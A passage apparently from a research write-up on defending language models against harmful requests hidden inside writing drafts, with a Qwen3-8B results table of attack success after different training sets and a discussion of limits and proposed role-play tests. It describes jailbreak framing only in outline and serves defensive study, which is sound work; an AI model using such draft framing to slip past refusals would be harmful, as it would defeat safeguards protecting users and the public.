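| Qwen3-8B | None | 99.00% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain harmful requests instead of drafts | 98.50% | −0.55% |
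| Qwen3-8B | Harmful drafts only | 68.75% | −3.76% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful and harmless drafts | 49.75% | −1.68% |

Training on plain harmful requests gave these models almost no protection against the same kind of request inside a draft. Training on harmful drafts alone protected Mistral completely but badly lowered its writing scores. Adding harmless drafts restored the scores without weakening the protection. The WildJailbreak experiments showed the same pattern, but these tests measured writing quality as well as refusals. The protection was much weaker on Qwen3, where half of the attacks still worked.

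These results probably apply only partly to fiction. The benchmarks cover long-form writing in general, so the average score could be good even if the stories got worse. Models graded the writing, and model judges often disagree with professional writers. The preferred replies to harmful drafts were stock refusals, so the training never rewarded a safe version of a dangerous scene. Kim and colleagues also framed the harmful content with editing instructions, which are easier to separate from that content than a plot or a character is.

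The best available comparison for role-play is in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, where training on pairs with personas barely changed CharacterEval scores. That is reassuring about role-play in general, but an overall score could hide a decline limited to villains. Running Yi and colleagues' villain test on the same model before and after training with framed pairs could show whether this happens. For stories, readers would also need to compare scenes without knowing which model wrote them, and to see enough scenes from each model to notice if they were all alike.
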